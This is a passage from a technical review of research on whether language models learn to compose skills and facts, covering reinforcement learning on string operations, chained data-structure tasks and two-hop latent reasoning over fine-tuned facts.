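A model that solves whole problems but fails on the single steps fits none of the three cases. Qu treats this as a sign that the researcher has broken the task into the wrong steps or tested them badly. The starting point is supposed to decide the outcome, as in the diagonal linear networks, but here an engineer can measure it in a real language model.

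Qu tested the idea on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns 82134 into 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and the model had to get every intermediate string right.

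All the models in the table first learned F and G separately, reaching nearly perfect accuracy on each. Some then trained on 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two. Finally, every model went through the same reinforcement learning.

| Model | Examples combining F and G | Pass@64 before reinforcement learning | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
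| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 18.0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 89.3% | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 63.3% | 54.8% | 97.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 98.7% | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 7.3% | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 53.3% | 19.2% | 86.8% |

The two Qwen models knew both operations but never combined them correctly in the test before reinforcement learning with GRPO, and they made no progress during it. GRPO can't learn from a problem on which every attempt fails, because there is no success to compare the failures with. A hundred examples were enough for the models to start learning.

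Gemma improved without any such examples, which seems to contradict the theory. But when Qu checked Gemma's training problems afterwards, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for it to improve. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and it implies that a score of zero on test problems does not reliably predict that training will fail.

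The same explanation fits Yuan and colleagues' success. Their first-stage model solved many level 2 problems when given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning could reward correct solutions.

The second measurement did less well. Some models had learned F by itself but had seen G only in 300 combined examples. They scored close to zero on G alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. Reinforcement learning raised their pass@1 from under 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that coverage has not yet been shown to predict anything beyond what full-solution support predicts.

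The table also shows that supervised fine-tuning on 300 worked examples raised Qwen3's pass@1 from 0 to 75.1% before reinforcement learning began. Imitation can therefore teach composition, at least for a task this simple, even though it failed to in the string experiment. As in that experiment, though, the model could write down each intermediate string, so its success is little evidence of whether it formed new features.

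### Chains of skills and switches between them

Training on separate skills does not reliably teach a model to combine them on harder tasks either. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data structures, the arrangements programs use to store information. One group of models practised single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. Another practised sequences of operations in which each step started from the result of the last. Both groups had the same number of training steps, and the main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The models trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on lengths up to 30.

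He and colleagues compared three kinds of sequence. When the model only had to repeat one operation, practice on single operations slightly improved its accuracy on long sequences. When it had to switch between inserting and deleting, this practice helped little or not at all, and accuracy stayed close to its starting level as the number of switches grew. The hardest tasks split the work into branches and then merged the results, so the model had to retrieve results from much earlier in its own text. On these tasks, all the models performed the single operations almost perfectly, but those that had practised only single operations soon fell to nearly zero on the complete tasks.

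Training on whole sequences of operations improved accuracy on the sequences and generally maintained or improved it on single operations. Versions of Llama and OLMo showed the same asymmetry when they had to switch operations. *OMEGA* (2025) had reported a similar pattern in mathematics, where reinforcement learning on separate skills led to strong results on each skill but rarely on problems that needed two of them.

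Compounding errors can explain some of the gap without any missing skill. If a model performs each step correctly 98% of the time and errors are independent, it completes 30 steps correctly only 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55% of the time. He and colleagues include compounding in their explanation, and add that a long sequence leads to intermediate states that practice on single steps may never have covered. But compounding alone doesn't easily explain why switching between operations made such a difference, since a switch adds no extra steps. The model apparently has to learn something about passing a result from one operation to a different one, though we can't tell from accuracy scores whether this requires a new feature.

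### Facts that a model can repeat but not combine

Fine-tuning can add new facts to a model. A base model can't know the spouse of a character whom researchers have just invented, but it can name the spouse after fine-tuning, so the link must be in the changed weights. It is still unclear whether the model can use a fine-tuned fact the way it uses knowledge from before fine-tuning.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this with questions that combine two facts. They invented 693 sets of three names, with two facts linking the names in each set, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The two-hop question is where Russ's spouse was born. Hay, the bridge entity, does not appear in the question.

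The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each question. For 450 of the sets, the training data also contained the two-hop question and its answer, with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data contained only the separate facts.

On these 243, the models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They could usually answer the two-hop question if they first wrote out that Russ is married to Hay. Without written reasoning, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure gave the right city about the same probability as a city picked from another question.

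Llama answered some two-hop questions correctly after either of two changes to the facts. The first was to always put both facts about a set in the same training document. Llama may not have had to combine the facts in this case, because the document links Russ directly to Showing. The second change was to use a real fact as the second one. For example, the researchers trained Llama on the invented fact that a person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Llama recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly.

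The second result is more informative because no document linked the invented person to Scala's creator. A fact learned in fine-tuning can therefore feed into a lookup that pretraining built, though this happened for only about a third of the facts the model had learned. A problem arose specifically when fine-tuning had supplied both facts.

### Where each fact has to be

One possible reason is that the two facts are stored in the wrong order across the layers. To answer without writing out the intermediate step, the model has to find both facts in a single pass from the first layer to the last. One layer must turn "Russ's spouse" into a representation of Hay, and a later layer must use that representation to find Showing. If the first fact is stored in layer 20 and the second in layer 10, the representation of Hay forms too late for layer 10 to use it. Writing the name down solves the problem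 because "Hay" then enters the model again at layer 1.

Balesni and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation. If fine-tuning stored each fact at a random depth, the order would be right about half the time, and the models would answer about half the questions. But fine-tuning may store most facts in the same few upper layers, in which case both links could usually end up above the point where the second one is needed.

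They therefore controlled the order of the facts across layers in Llama, which has 32 layers. They trained the first facts using only layers 0 to 12 and the second facts using only layers 12 to 24, with all other layers frozen. Then they trained every layer on the two-hop examples and repeated the cycle. Accuracy on new two-hop questions stayed at chance. The test is imperfect because the staged training also weakened the models' recall of the separate facts, and the last stage could have moved some facts to other layers. Still, the result makes the wrong order unlikely to be the main cause.

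Another explanation is that the two facts rely on different representations of Hay. Training on the fact that Russ is married to Hay reinforces any activation that makes the readout produce the word "Hay". Training on Hay's birthplace teaches the model to respond to the activation it computes after reading "Hay". Nothing in the training makes these two activations alike. On this account, layers 0 to 12 could have stored the first fact early enough but in a form that layers 12 to 24 couldn't use.

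*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, November 2026) supports this explanation. It tested looped transformers, which run their layers more than once, on an artificial set of facts. A standard transformer and an ordinary looped one answered almost no two-hop questions whose bridge entity had been absent from the two-hop training examples. Zhang and Chen then converted the bridge entity into its token's input vector and passed that to the second loop. Two of three versions of this design answered the questions almost perfectly when they were trained only on the answers. When they were trained on every token, as language models are, accuracy rose and then declined, even though the models still recalled both facts.

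Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found a related mismatch in Qwen and Llama models. After ordinary fine-tuning on a person's new citizenship, a model named the new country correctly, but when asked for the head of state of the person's country, it answered for the old one. To find the head of state, the model used the country represented in its middle layers, which was still the old one because fine-tuning had written the new country near the output. This matches the depth profile that Billa measured in other kinds of fine-tuning.

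Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, stores a new fact in the form that the second lookup uses. Models trained this way combined new facts more often than they combined facts from pretraining. The method also worked on Balesni and colleagues' test. So fine-tuning can make a new fact usable inside the model, and the earlier failures came from where and how ordinary fine-tuning stores new facts. As with the spare neuron in Boursier and Flammarion's theorem, a different way of training could reach a solution that the default method missed.

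### The same weakness after pretraining

Even without fine-tuning, pretrained models fail to combine two facts they know when answering many two-hop questions about real people and places. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier analyses in which the model had found the bridge entity linking the two facts, but its higher layers often did not use that entity. When a pretrained model answers correctly, the combined fact may have appeared in its training data.

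*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tests more cleanly what pretraining teaches. The study trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from random weights, on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of web text. The test prompt gave the birth years of three people, then said which of them shared a birth year with each of three other people. The model had to complete a sentence with the birth year of one of those other people, without writing any reasoning. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time.

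Almost all the models scored within five percentage points of chance. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. The extra step caused the difficulty, since every model was at least 99% accurate when the short prompt stated the year directly.

This is only a partial control for the fine-tuning experiments, because Allen-Zhu's models had the facts in the prompt, where attention can reach all of them at once, whereas Balesni and colleagues' models had to retrieve them from their weights. When Balesni and colleagues put their invented facts in the prompt, Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions correctly without fine-tuning. It had trained on roughly fifteen times as much text as Allen-Zhu's models of the same size, so the skill may develop late in training. Still,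 if a model barely learns to combine two facts in its prompt from a trillion tokens, a small fine-tuning set is unlikely to be enough for it to learn to do so with facts stored in its weights.

In earlier experiments in the same series, a model pretrained only on error-free maths solutions had not learned to correct its own mistakes. LoRA could not teach it to do so afterwards, and training every weight worked only when it lasted about as long as pretraining. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends putting examples of multi-step reasoning into the pretraining data from an early stage. Since the same weights could learn the skill with enough further training, the obstacle, at least for error correction, was the amount of training.
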